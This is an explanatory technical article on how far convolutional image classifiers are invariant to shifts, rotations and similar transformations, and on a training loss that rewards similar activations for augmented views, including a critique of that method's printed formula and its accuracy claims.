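# Invariance to identity-preserving image transformations in neural networks, and training methods that aim for it

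## Identity-preserving transformations and what it means for a network to be invariant

An identity-preserving transformation changes an image but leaves the depicted object the same. Shifting a photograph of a dog a few pixels to the left, tilting it, enlarging it slightly or dimming it can change nearly every pixel value, but the photograph still shows the same dog. People tolerate such changes without noticing them, and computer vision researchers have wanted artificial neural networks to tolerate them too since the early days of the field. Researchers still disagree about how much of this tolerance trained networks have and whether training should aim for it. The strictest form of tolerance is invariance, which means that a network's internal response is the same for the changed image as for the original.

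### From pixels to a label

*Data augmentation and image understanding* (Hernández-García, 2020) defines object recognition, in its simplest form, as assigning an image to one of a fixed set of classes using only its pixel values. A common test bed is CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as dog, ship and truck. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the input to the network is a list of 3,072 numbers.

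A convolutional network processes that list in successive steps called layers. All-CNN, which several experiments on invariance use, is a small example with nine convolutional layers and about 1.3 million adjustable weights. Its first layer has 96 filters. Each filter covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, multiplies the values in the patch by its weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative result with zero. Repeating this across the image yields a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. The second layer's filters combine the 96 maps in the same way, and each later layer does the same with the maps from the layer before it. Two of the layers move their filters in steps of two positions, which halves the width and height of the maps, so later filters draw on larger portions of the original image. The ninth layer produces one map for each of the ten classes. The network averages each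 map to a single number, and the softmax function converts the ten numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs. The layer's representation of an image is the vector formed by listing these activations in a fixed order. All-CNN's first layer represents a CIFAR-10 photograph with close to 100,000 numbers. Two images have similar representations at a layer if their vectors are close, for instance if the mean squared difference between the entries is small.

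The weights start out random. During training, a program runs a batch of labelled images through the network, computes a loss (a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability) and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the training images is an epoch. Hernández-García trained All-CNN on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, with batches of 128 images.

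Data augmentation applies a fresh random transformation to an image each time it comes up in training, before the network receives it, and keeps the label unchanged. Over 350 epochs, the network receives 350 different views of every seed image. The technique has been in use since at least the 1990s, and its effect on accuracy helps explain its popularity. In *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, Hernández-García and König (2018) found that random flips and small shifts alone raised test accuracy by about 8.5% on average, relative to the same networks without them. Weight decay and dropout, two standard methods that restrain the network itself, raised it by about 3%.

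Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2020) point out in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance* that supervised training with data augmentation does not mark two views as coming from the same photograph. Successive views of one CIFAR-10 image are on average about 390 weight updates apart, and they are connected only by a label that 5,000 training images share. The loss falls when the network classifies both views as "dog", but it does not directly depend on whether they produce similar activations in the intermediate layers.

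### The transformations in concrete terms

Hernández-García and colleagues combined all the geometric changes into one affine transformation, a map that sends each point (x, y) of the image to a new point (x′, y′) and keeps straight lines straight:

```
[ x′ ]   [ h·a·cos θ    −b·sin(θ+φ)    t ] [ x ]
[ y′ ] = [ a·sin θ       b·cos(θ+φ)    u ] [ y ]
[ 1  ]   [ 0             0             1 ] [ 1 ]
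```

Here h flips the image left to right, a and b stretch or shrink it horizontally and vertically, θ rotates it, φ shears it (slants it, like italic letters), and t and u shift it. With h, a and b at 1 and both angles at zero, the first row reduces to x′ = x + t, a sideways shift. A rotation of 22.5 degrees alone moves the point (10, 0), ten pixels to the right of the centre, to about (9.2, 3.8).

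Two further transformations change the pixel values but not the geometry. Contrast adjustment replaces a value v with γ(v − m) + m, where m is the mean value, so a γ between 0 and 1 moves every value towards the mean. Brightness adjustment adds a constant δ. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel of 0.8 in an image with a mean of 0.5 becomes 0.65 when γ is 0.5, and adding a δ of 0.25 then raises it to 0.9.

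| Change | Range in training | Values used to measure invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip (h) | yes or no, equal chance | yes or no |
| Shift (t, u), as a share of image size | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 or 0.05 |
| Scale (a, b) | 0.85 to 1.15 | 0.925 or 1.075 |
| Rotation (θ) | −22.5° to 22.5° | −11.25° or 11.25° |
| Shear (φ) | −0.15 to 0.15 | −0.075 or 0.075 |
| Contrast (γ) | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.75 or 1.25 |
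| Brightness (δ) | −0.25 to 0.25 | −0.125 or 0.125 |

On a CIFAR-10 image, the largest shift is about three pixels. During training, the program draws the values from a bell curve cut off at the ends, so most changes are milder than the ranges suggest. Only about 28% of rotations exceed 11.25 degrees. Hernández-García's thesis gives the same ranges for related experiments but with a uniform distribution, under which half of the rotations would exceed 11.25 degrees. For measurement, Hernández-García and colleagues halved the ranges and used only the end points, so every test image underwent changes of the same size.

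The thesis describes its choice of transformations as arbitrary, with the sole criterion that the objects should generally stay recognisable. Which transformations preserve identity depends on the task. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) studied handwritten digits in arbitrary rotations and had to leave out the 9, since an upside-down 6 looks just like it. Ships photographed from above have no right way up, so every rotation is harmless. Dogs do have a right way up, and ordinary photo collections rarely show them upside down.

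### Invariance, equivariance and robustness

Write T for a transformation and f for whatever the network, or some stack of its layers, computes from an image x. Then f is invariant to T if

f(T(x)) = f(x).

The mean pixel value of an image is a simple example: a photograph and its mirror image have exactly the same one. Equivariance is the looser condition that the output changes in a predictable way,

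f(T(x)) = M f(x),

for some known or learnable map M. Kvinge and colleagues give the example of an object detector that draws a box around each object. When the image rotates, the box ought to rotate with it. Invariance is then the special case in which M changes nothing. The two also work together in network design. A convolutional layer that moves its filters one pixel at a time is equivariant to shifts (leaving aside the image's edges), because moving the dog moves the "dog's ear" response on the map by the same amount. The average over the map does not change when the response moves, so averaging turns equivariance into invariance.

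Kvinge and colleagues state these definitions for groups, which are sets of transformations that can be chained together and undone, such as the eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees. They acknowledge that rescaling does not fit this framework. Real networks rarely satisfy the equations exactly, so researchers measure how invariant a network is, typically by comparing the distance between an image and its view with the average distance between different images.

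A network is robust to T if its accuracy does not fall on transformed images, so robustness depends only on the final labels. If a network labels 92 of 100 photographs correctly and still gets 92 right when all of them are dimmed, it is robust to dimming, however much its internal activations change. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Hernández-García and colleagues call representations "robust" when they are measuring the similarity of activations, and Kvinge and colleagues complain that the meaning of "invariant" changes with the context.

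A network can have one of these properties without another. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph and 0.6 for a tilted copy. The label stays the same, so the network is robust on this image, but its output is not invariant. A network that returned the same ten probabilities for every picture would be perfectly invariant but useless as a classifier. Kvinge and colleagues found that untrained networks, with random weights, changed their output probabilities less under rotation than trained networks did. They suspect that an untrained network responds very little to its input. However, the features inside the untrained networks were less invariant than those inside the trained ones when distances were measured relative to the spread between images.

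### An invariant whole from parts that are not

Kvinge and colleagues split a network into a feature extractor f₁, which turns the image x into a representation, and a classifier f₂, which turns the representation into an output. The whole network is f₂(f₁(x)), and they prove two statements about it.

If the feature extractor f₁ is invariant to T, so is the whole network, because f₁(T(x)) = f₁(x) and the classifier f₂ receives the same input in both cases. The converse is false, since a network can be invariant even when its feature extractor is not. For example, take an image of two pixels (x, y), and let T swap them. Let f₁(x, y) = (2x, y) and f₂(x, y) = (x + 2y)/4. Together they compute the average, (x + y)/2, which does not change under the swap. But f₁ maps the image (1, 3) to (2, 3) and the swapped image (3, 1) to (6, 1), and f₂ maps both of these representations to 2. The classifier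 is not invariant by itself either, since it maps (2, 3) to 2 and (3, 2) to 1.75. The network is invariant because f₂ gives the second value twice the weight of the first, which offsets the doubling in f₁, so inspecting either part alone would not reveal the invariance.

An unchanged label does not establish that a network's internal layers are invariant, because the representation can change without affecting the output. The widely used ResNet50, for example, describes an image with 2,048 numbers just before its last layer. In its usual form, that layer computes 1,000 class scores as weighted sums of those numbers, so there are at least 1,048 independent directions in which the representation can change without affecting any score. Tilting or shifting an image could move its representation a long way in those directions and leave the output exactly the same. Experiments are needed to determine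 whether real transformations do this.

As Kvinge and colleagues point out, the first statement holds only for exact invariance. If a feature has the value 0.49 for an image and 0.51 for its view, and the classifier's threshold is 0.5, the image and its view get different labels even though the feature is nearly invariant.

### Why people expected invariance

Much of the expectation comes from neuroscience. In primates, object recognition depends on the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, define the task as telling an object apart from all others over a range of identity-preserving transformations. They report that many single IT neurons respond selectively to faces or other complex shapes and tolerate some change in position,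 size, pose and lighting. They also describe an experiment in which simple linear classifiers could read an object's category from the firing of about 200 IT neurons, despite variation in the object's position and size, but failed on a simulated V1 population of equal size.

IT neurons tolerate shifts in position better than V1 neurons partly because their receptive fields are larger. According to the review *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information*, a V1 neuron near the centre of gaze responds to a patch of the visual field 0.5 to 2 degrees across, compared with 2 to 10 degrees in V4 and 10 to 30 degrees in IT. A small shift can therefore move an edge out of a V1 neuron's receptive field but hardly matters to an IT neuron's response. In 2010, Rust and DiCarlo compared V4 and IT in *Selectivity and Tolerance ("Invariance") Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates*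 and found that the IT population was better at discriminating objects across changes in position, scale and context. Larger receptive fields accounted for some of the gain, and the rest came from IT neurons' responses ranking objects in a more consistent order.

Recordings from people support this. Isik, Meyers and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of invariant object recognition in the human visual system*, used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They could read out an object's identity from 60 milliseconds after the image appeared, but could do so across changes in size only from around 125 milliseconds, and across changes in position only from around 150. Tolerance to small changes also emerged earlier than tolerance to large ones.

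Ratan Murty and Arun (2017), in *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, object that comparing size with position in this way means little unless both changes alter the image equally. They matched the total pixel change and recorded from 127 IT neurons in two monkeys. The neurons were still slightly more tolerant to changes in size than in position, but the difference between these two and rotation was larger. After large changes, 42% of the neurons kept their preferences across size and position, but only 28% did across rotations in the image plane or in depth. So tolerance grows along the ventral stream, but it is partial even in IT and weaker for some transformations than for others.

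A network trained to recognise objects also works in stages, so one might expect its later layers to behave like the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Hernández-García and colleagues cite theoretical work by Achille and Soatto suggesting that optimisation itself should produce invariance to "nuisance factors", the properties of an image that have no bearing on its label. They doubt that this happens in practice, arguing that networks have so much capacity, and labels constrain them so little, that training can settle on features quite unlike those of human perception. DiCarlo and Cox question the goal itself, arguing that the brain recognises objects well without making its single neurons invariant. These doubts leave open whether training on labels and augmented images produces invariance, whether researchers must include it explicitly in the loss, and whether it is the right goal.

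## Evidence that ordinary training leaves representations sensitive

The first evidence came from predicted labels rather than activations. Convolutional networks had long been thought to ignore small changes to an image. Azulay and Weiss (2018) recall in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that Kunihiko Fukushima argued in the 1980s that shifting a pattern would not affect the output of his neocognitron, a forerunner of convolutional networks. He demonstrated this on shifted, rescaled or slightly deformed characters. Modern training also uses random crops, so a network receives each photograph at many positions and sizes. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups tested the networks of that decade and found that the architecture and the crops together were not enough to make them ignore small changes.

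### Labels that change when the object does not

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They rotated test images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size, or three pixels on CIFAR-10. In one test, they gave each image a single random rotation and shift. In a much harsher test, they tried 775 combinations on each image (31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts) and counted the image as correct only if the network labelled it correctly every time.

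| Data and training | Original images | Random change | Worst of 775 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, with random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, with random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |

On CIFAR-10, random rotations alone lowered the standard network's accuracy to 75.4%, while random shifts alone lowered it only to 88.5%. Some of this drop could come from content lost at the image edges, but random transformations still lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 70.2% when Engstrom and colleagues added a black border to keep the whole image in view.

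The last column counts an image as a failure if any one of 775 combinations causes an error, and for most images only a small share of them did. Still, the worst of just ten random changes to each image lowered the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20.1%. Training on rotated and shifted images nearly eliminated the accuracy loss from random changes on CIFAR-10. It helped less on ImageNet, where it also lowered accuracy on the original images by ten percentage points.

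Azulay and Weiss shifted 1,000 ImageNet photographs by a single pixel, which people cannot see, and counted how often the predicted label changed in several widely used networks. With ordinary crops, it changed for 5% to 14% of the images, depending on the network. When they shrank the photographs to about 100 pixels and placed them on a black background, it changed for 11% to 29%. In ResNet50, shifting the small photographs by one pixel changed the probability of the top class by about nine percentage points on average, so near-ties between two classes do not explain all of the label changes.

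Azulay and Weiss think the networks fail because small photographs on black backgrounds look unlike anything in the training set. Photographers tend to frame a given subject in similar ways. Almost all ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for instance, are centred close-ups of the dog's face, and a network can label all of those correctly while tolerating shifts only in pictures of that kind. To test this idea, Azulay and Weiss returned to ordinary crops and rated each test image by its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's label for the most typical images, but it did for nearly 30% of the least typical ones.

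Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested images much further from ordinary photographs. They rendered 3D models of 30 objects, such as a school bus and a fire truck, and ran the images through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. It labelled 83% of the common views correctly, but in random poses its accuracy for the median object was only 3.09%. The rendering was therefore not the main cause of the errors. The 3.09% figure somewhat overstates the classifier's sensitivity to pose, because a random pose can place the object so far from the camera that it is tiny, or so close that it fills the frame.

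In a second test, Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network had labelled correctly and changed one setting at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees for pitch (tipping the object forwards or backwards) and two pixels for a sideways move. They also trained another network, AlexNet, on the difficult poses. Its error rate on such poses fell from 99.7% to 6.7% for the 30 objects in training, but was still 89.2% for seven other objects from the same classes. Turning a solid object reveals new surfaces, so it is harder for a network to handle than tilting a photograph. Even so, the result agrees with Azulay and Weiss's finding that networks learned to tolerate changes to images like those in training, but that this tolerance did not carry over well to other images.

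Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, looked for a cause in the architecture. When a layer moves its filters one pixel at a time, shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount, but most networks also have layers that shrink the maps by skipping positions. Max-pooling, a common example, keeps the larger value of each neighbouring pair. It turns the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the sequence shifts by one place, with the last value wrapping around to the start, max-pooling produces 1, 1, 1, 1 and the pattern is lost. With each further layer of this kind, the network tolerates fewer shifts exactly. Azulay and Weiss calculate that InceptionResNetV2, which shrinks its maps 60-fold in each direction, can guarantee exact tolerance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

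Zhang measured how often a network gives the same label to two random shifts of one image. On ImageNet, the rate was 89.2% for ResNet50 and 78.2% for the older AlexNet. On CIFAR-10, a VGG network reached 88.1% when trained without shifted images and 96.6% when trained with them. Zhang proposed blurring each feature map slightly before downsampling it. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) later proposed a downsampling method that does not strictly need the blur.

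These experiments all measure robustness, but they also provide evidence about representations. Two images with identical activations at any layer would get the same label, so a changed label means that the representation changed at every layer. The label does not show how large these changes were, and internal representations may change even when the label stays the same.

### The invariance score

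Hernández-García and colleagues therefore measured the activations directly. Take one layer with D activations, and write fₖ(x) for the k-th activation when the input is image x. The distance between two images at that layer is the mean squared difference between their activations:

d(xᵢ, xⱼ) = (1/D) Σₖ (fₖ(xᵢ) − fₖ(xⱼ))²

Suppose a layer has four activations, with values (2, 0, 1, 3) for one image and (1, 0, 1, 1) for another. The squared differences are 1, 0, 0 and 4, so the distance is 5/4, or 1.25. Dividing by D, here 4, prevents a layer from having larger distances just because it has more activations.

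It is hard to know whether 1.25 is a lot. Activations might range from 0 to 1 in one layer and from 0 to 100 in the next. The score solves this by comparing the distance between an image and its view with the average distance between that image and all N images in the test set. If G(xᵢ) is a randomly transformed view of xᵢ, the invariance score is

Sᵢ = 1 − d(xᵢ, G(xᵢ)) / [(1/N) Σⱼ d(xᵢ, xⱼ)]

(The average includes the image's distance to itself, which is zero, but this hardly matters in a test set of 10,000 images.)

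For example, if a photograph of a dog lies at a distance of 0.3 from its tilted copy and at an average distance of 0.4 from the images in the test set, its score is 1 − 0.3/0.4 = 0.25. A score of 1 means that the image and its view have identical activations, and a score of 0 means that the view is as far from the original as an average test image is. The score is negative when the view is farther away than that, and it has no lower limit. If the tilted copy were at a distance of 0.5, the score would be 1 − 0.5/0.4 = −0.25.

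The score does not depend on the overall scale of the activations. If we multiply every activation in the layer by a constant c, every squared difference grows by a factor of c². The distances in the example become 0.3c² and 0.4c², the c² cancels, and the score is still 0.25. Otherwise, a network could appear more invariant by shrinking its activations. However, the score does depend on how far apart a layer places different images, so it can change even if the distance between an image and its view does not.

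The same formula can be applied to raw pixels, with pixel values in place of activations, to give a baseline. Pixels usually have some invariance by this measure, because a dimmed or slightly shifted photograph already resembles its original more than it resembles most other photographs. If a network's layers make its representations more invariant, the representations should score higher than the pixels.

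### What the score showed

Hernández-García and colleagues applied the score to All-CNN and two networks with quite different designs. WRN-28-10, a wide residual network, has 28 layers and about 36.5 million weights, and adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output. DenseNet has only about 0.8 million weights, and each layer in a block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block. The researchers trained all three networks on CIFAR-10. They also trained All-CNN and WRN-28-10 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes.

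The networks were competent classifiers. Hernández-García reports CIFAR-10 test accuracies of 91.5% for All-CNN, 94.6% for the wide residual network and 94.9% for DenseNet. On Tiny ImageNet, All-CNN reached 51.1% and the wide residual network 61.5%.

The researchers generated five views of every test image and computed each view's score after every convolutional layer in All-CNN and after every block in the other two networks. On CIFAR-10, this gave 50,000 scores per layer. Each view combined the same transformations as in training, at half their maximum strength. Because each view combined all the transformations, it was probably somewhat more distorted than the average training view, but every setting was well within the training range. This makes the test fairer than those with unusual poses or black backgrounds, where the unfamiliarity of the images could always explain the failure.

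For all three networks and both datasets, the scores hardly rose above those of the raw pixels, and Hernández-García adds that in most cases the layers did not improve on the pixels at all. In the primate ventral stream, by contrast, tolerance grows from one area to the next.

Hernández-García illustrates the finding with a photograph and six other images, some of which are transformed copies of it. All six are equally far from the photograph in All-CNN's top layer, although a person would immediately pick out the copies. This single, hand-picked example shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. The evidence for a general lack of invariance comes from the scores across the whole test set.

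Training on transformed images does improve labeling. It raised the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on randomly transformed images from 60.9% to 90.9%, and it raised the rate at which Zhang's VGG gave two shifted copies of an image the same label from 88.1% to 96.6%. The low scores therefore do not mean that augmentation failed. A network can apparently learn to label many views of a dog correctly without bringing their representations close together.

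Hernández-García and colleagues also followed All-CNN as it trained on CIFAR-10. At each layer, they measured the average distance between views of the same seed image, relative to the average distance between all pairs of images in the batch. This ratio kept rising during training, although one might expect it to fall as the network learns to recognize objects. The views may not have moved apart in absolute terms, because the ratio can also rise when other images move closer together. The rise is also hard to reconcile with the finding by Kvinge and colleagues that features were more invariant in trained networks than in untrained ones, although that study used a different measure and different transformations.

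### Why labels might not be enough

Hernández-García and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the combination of a large network and a loss that constrains it very little. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 for both a photograph and its tilted copy, the classification loss is about 0.01 for each and can barely fall further, however much the two images' activations differ in the middle layers. Training therefore favours any features that separate the classes at the output, and Hernández-García points out that nothing specifies what those features should be like.

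All-CNN's last layer, like ResNet50's, allows the representation to differ between transformed views of an image without changing the output. It reduces the 192 numbers at each position of the feature map to ten, so changes in some directions of the representation have no effect on the output. Training on labels therefore doesn't push the views to match in those directions.

The researchers connect this to work by Ilyas and colleagues, who suggested that images contain patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to people. If such a pattern helps separate dogs from cats, training on labels alone does not discourage a network from using it, even if the pattern changes considerably when the photograph is tilted.

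Azulay and Weiss reached a similar conclusion from how the labels behaved. In their view, a network can reach zero training error by tolerating shifts only in the training images, and the loss does not encourage it to tolerate shifts in other images.

Zhang tested this kind of explanation more directly by comparing VGG networks with fixed blur filters to networks whose filters started with the same values but could change during training. If the classification loss favoured consistency, training should have kept the blur or improved on it. Accuracy was about the same, but shifted copies of an image received the same label less often with the adjustable filters: 97.3% against 98.4% for the five-value filter, and 97.5% against 98.0% for the three-value one. The differences are small and concern labels, not activations, but they suggest that training on labels does not reliably produce the more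 tolerant network, even when it would be just as accurate.

The activations may score low on invariance because the loss places no constraint on the features, but this is still a hypothesis. The low scores could also come from the architecture, for example from the skipped positions that Zhang identified. One way to separate the two explanations is to keep the architecture and change the loss. Hernández-García and colleagues did this by adding a term that rewards similar activations for views of the same image, and the scores went up.

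## Data augmentation invariance: adding a similarity term to the training loss

Hernández-García and colleagues call their method data augmentation invariance. It keeps the network, labels and transformations of ordinary training, but puts several views of each photograph into the same batch and adds a term to the loss that grows with the distance between their activations. In ordinary training, two views of one photograph are hundreds of weight updates apart, so the program never has both sets of activations available to compare. The idea came partly from biological vision. What reaches the eye changes little from one moment to the next, and this continuity may help the brain connect different views of an object.

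### The algorithm

One training step works as follows:

1. Draw some seed images and make M random views of each. Together, the views form the batch B.
2. Run the batch through the network and keep the activations of every layer that the term covers.
3. At each of these layers, compute the distance d between every two views in the batch. This is the same mean squared difference as in the invariance score.
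4. Average the distances within each seed's group of views, and also over the whole batch.
5. Divide the within-group distance by the batch distance. The ratio is the layer's invariance term.
6. Multiply each layer's ratio by a weight, add the results to the classification loss, and adjust the network to lower the total.

Write Sₖ for the group of views made from seed k, and |Sₖ| and |B| for the number of views in the group and in the batch. The invariance term at layer l is then

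```
          Σₖ (1/|Sₖ|²) Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ)    over all xᵢ, xⱼ in Sₖ
L_inv  =  ---------------------------------------------------
             (1/|B|²) Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ)     over all xᵢ, xⱼ in B
```

Computing the term requires no labels, only a record of which views share a seed. Shrinking all the activations does not change its value, as with the invariance score. A network can lower the term only by moving views of the same photograph closer together, moving different photographs further apart, or both. Hernández-García therefore classes it as a contrastive loss, meaning a loss that pulls related examples together and pushes others apart.

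The total loss combines the invariance terms with the classification loss L_obj:

```
L  =  (1 − α) · L_obj  +  Σ α(l) · L_inv(l)    over all covered layers l
```

The layer weights α(l) add up to α, which Hernández-García and colleagues set to 0.1, so the classification loss keeps a weight of 0.9. The layer weights rise exponentially with depth, and the last is ten times the first. In the nine-layer All-CNN, the first layer's weight is about 0.003 and the last layer's is about 0.027. The rise imitates the growing tolerance along the ventral stream. It also suits convolutional networks, whose early layers are roughly equivariant to shifts. An equivariant layer could respond identically to two shifted views only if its responses were the same everywhere in the image. Hernández-García and colleagues did not systematically study how to distribute the weights, but they report that other distributions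 made no significant difference to accuracy.

### Does the term depend on the batch?

Hernández-García and colleagues state that the term depends neither on the batch size nor on M, but the formula as printed grows with the number of seeds. Its denominator is an average over the whole batch, while its numerator sums the group averages without dividing by the number of seeds.

To see the effect in a small batch, suppose a layer has a single activation, so the distance between two views is the squared difference of their activations. One seed's two views have activations 0 and 1, and another's have 3 and 4. The first seed's four ordered pairs (counting each view paired with itself, as the formula does) have distances of 0, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.5. The second seed's average is also 0.5. The average over all 16 pairs in the batch is 5, so the term is (0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.2. Now add two more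 seeds whose views have the same activations as the first two. The average distances within each seed and across the batch stay the same, but the term doubles to 0.4.

| Batch | Seeds | M | Sum of group averages | Batch average | Term as printed | Term divided by number of seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1}, {3, 4} | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| {0, 1}, {3, 4}, {0, 1}, {3, 4} | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
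| {0, 1, 0, 1}, {3, 4, 3, 4} | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The second and third batches both contain eight views, so the printed term also depends on M at a fixed batch size. Dividing by the number of seeds removes the discrepancy here, but a weaker dependence on M remains in general because a view's distance to itself is always zero. These zeros make up half of a group's pairs when M is 2 but only an eighth when M is 8. With fresh random views, the group average therefore rises somewhat with M, even if the typical distance between two different views stays the same.

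Omitting the division by the number of seeds makes the term much stronger. The thesis reports eight views per image and a "real batch size" equal to that of the original recipes. For All-CNN that is 128, which most likely means 16 photographs with eight views each. If views of one photograph were no closer together than views of different photographs, the printed term would be about 14 at each layer, and the divided version about 0.9. After weighting, the printed term would add 1.4 to the total loss and the divided version 0.09. The weighted classification loss of a network that guesses evenly among ten classes is about 2.1, so the printed formula would make invariance a major goal early in training, rather than the minor one it would be with the division.

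The 2019 and 2020 versions of the paper and the thesis all print the sum. However, Hernández-García and colleagues describe the term in words as the average difference between views of the same image relative to the average over all pairs, which fits the divided version and comes much closer to their claim. The error may therefore be only in the printed formula. The training code would show which version they used, and Hernández-García's web page *Publications* links to code for a closely related study from 2019. The number of seeds is constant within a single experiment, so using the sum is equivalent to using a larger α and does not undermine the results below. But anyone who copies the formula with α at 0.1 and uses a different batch size would change the balance between invariance and classification.

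### What happened to the representations

The experiments used the three networks and two datasets on which ordinary training had left the scores near those of raw pixels. The similarity term covered every convolutional layer in All-CNN, the output of each residual block in the wide residual network, and the first convolution and the output of each dense block in DenseNet. M was 8, except for the wide residual network on Tiny ImageNet, where it was 4 and the batch size was 32. The other training settings came from the original recipes, which were tuned for classification alone.

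With the similarity term in the loss, the invariance scores rose with depth in all three networks. All-CNN and the wide residual network achieved this more easily on CIFAR-10 than on Tiny ImageNet. In the 2019 version of the paper, Hernández-García and colleagues note that the rise did not continue in All-CNN's last layer, which produces the class scores, even though that layer's invariance term had the largest weight. They think the classification loss dominates the features there.

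The invariance score and the similarity term compare the same two kinds of distance, so higher scores show mainly that the optimisation worked. Higher scores were not guaranteed, however, because they were measured on test images not used in training, and Azulay and Weiss had suspected that networks learn tolerance only for images like those in the training set. With the added term, the same architectures can produce much more invariant representations, so their design alone does not explain the low scores after ordinary training. The test transformations were milder versions of the training ones, so the scores do not measure invariance to other changes, such as blur or a new viewpoint.

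In ordinary training, All-CNN's ratio of within-seed to overall distance kept rising. With the similarity term, the ratio rose during the first epochs and then fell at every layer except the last. Hernández-García conjectures that this pattern is linked to a theory by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, in which a network first gains information about the labels and later discards information about the input. He also notes that Saxe and colleagues found these two phases only in some networks, depending on the activation function.

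Training took about 10% longer on average. A batch of 128 views contains 8,128 distinct pairs, but a program can compute all their squared distances together, because each depends only on the two vectors' lengths and inner product, and one matrix multiplication gives all the inner products.

### Did accuracy suffer?

In the 2020 paper, Hernández-García and colleagues write that the improvement comes at "no cost" in classification performance. The thesis has the more careful "little or no cost", and reports these test accuracies:

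| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | With the invariance term | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, All-CNN | 91.48% | 92.47% | +0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 94.58% | 94.86% | +0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 94.88% | 93.98% | −0.90 |
| Tiny ImageNet, All-CNN | 51.09% | 52.57% | +1.48 |
| Tiny ImageNet, wide residual network | 61.49% | 61.23% | −0.26 |

"No cost" is true of All-CNN, which improved on both datasets. Its top-five accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, the share of images whose correct class was among its top five guesses, also rose from 73.48% to 76.53%. The wide residual network hardly changed. It classified 28 more of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, a difference that chance in the choice of test images could easily produce. On Tiny ImageNet, its top-five accuracy rose slightly while its ordinary accuracy fell. DenseNet clearly got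 worse on CIFAR-10, where its errors rose by nearly 18%, from 512 to 602. Size is not an obvious explanation, because although DenseNet was the smallest of the three networks, All-CNN is not much larger and improved by a similar margin.

The thesis reports one figure per model and doesn't show how much results vary across repeated training runs, so even the larger differences are hard to interpret. For All-CNN with the invariance term on CIFAR-10, the 2019 paper reports 92.2% and the thesis reports 92.47%. If the two figures come from separate runs, differences of a few tenths of a percentage point mean little.

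Hernández-García argues that the comparison puts his method at a disadvantage because the learning rates and batch sizes suited ordinary training, and he expects better accuracy with proper tuning. This is plausible but untested for DenseNet. The comparison may also favour the method, because only the networks trained with the term received several views of each photograph per batch. Part of All-CNN's gain could come from those extra views. For these five pairs, "usually little loss of accuracy, with one clear exception" would be a fairer summary than "no loss".

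### Training without a classification loss

Hernandez-Garcia and Konig (2019) proposed in *Learning Representational Invariance Instead of Categorization* that an invariance term might shape the features well enough for a network to do without the classification loss. They presented the idea in a workshop for studies that state their hypotheses in advance. They expected the resulting features to be closer to human perception and harder to fool with adversarial perturbations (tiny changes to an image, computed to cause an error), and still good enough for accurate classification.

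Similarity between views cannot by itself teach a network that two different dogs belong together. The proposal therefore adds class-wise invariance, which Belharbi and colleagues had introduced in 2017 as a supplement to the classification loss. It is the same ratio with different groups. Instead of the views of one seed, each group Tᵣ contains all the images of class r in the batch:

```
         Σᵣ (1/|Tᵣ|²) Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ)    over all xᵢ, xⱼ in Tᵣ
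L_C  =   --------------------------------------------------
            (1/|B|²) Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ)     over all xᵢ, xⱼ in B
```

The total loss is then a weighted sum of the view-wise and class-wise terms over all layers, with no classification term. Training still uses the labels, but only to decide which images belong in the same group.

Hernández-García trained All-CNN on CIFAR-10 in this way, and it failed to learn the ten classes. The images fell into only two clusters, roughly animals and vehicles, and a single direction of the representation accounted for nearly 100% of the variation between them. He did not find the cause, but suggested that training may have got stuck in a poor solution that small weight changes could not improve. When he added the classification loss back, accuracy was again comparable to that of ordinary training.

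The formula suggests another explanation. If the network maps every animal to one point and every vehicle to another, the distance between images of the same class is zero, as is the distance between views of the same seed, while the average distance over the batch is well above zero. Both terms are then zero, their lowest possible value. Mapping each of the ten classes to its own point would also make both terms zero, so the loss is the same for two clusters as for ten.

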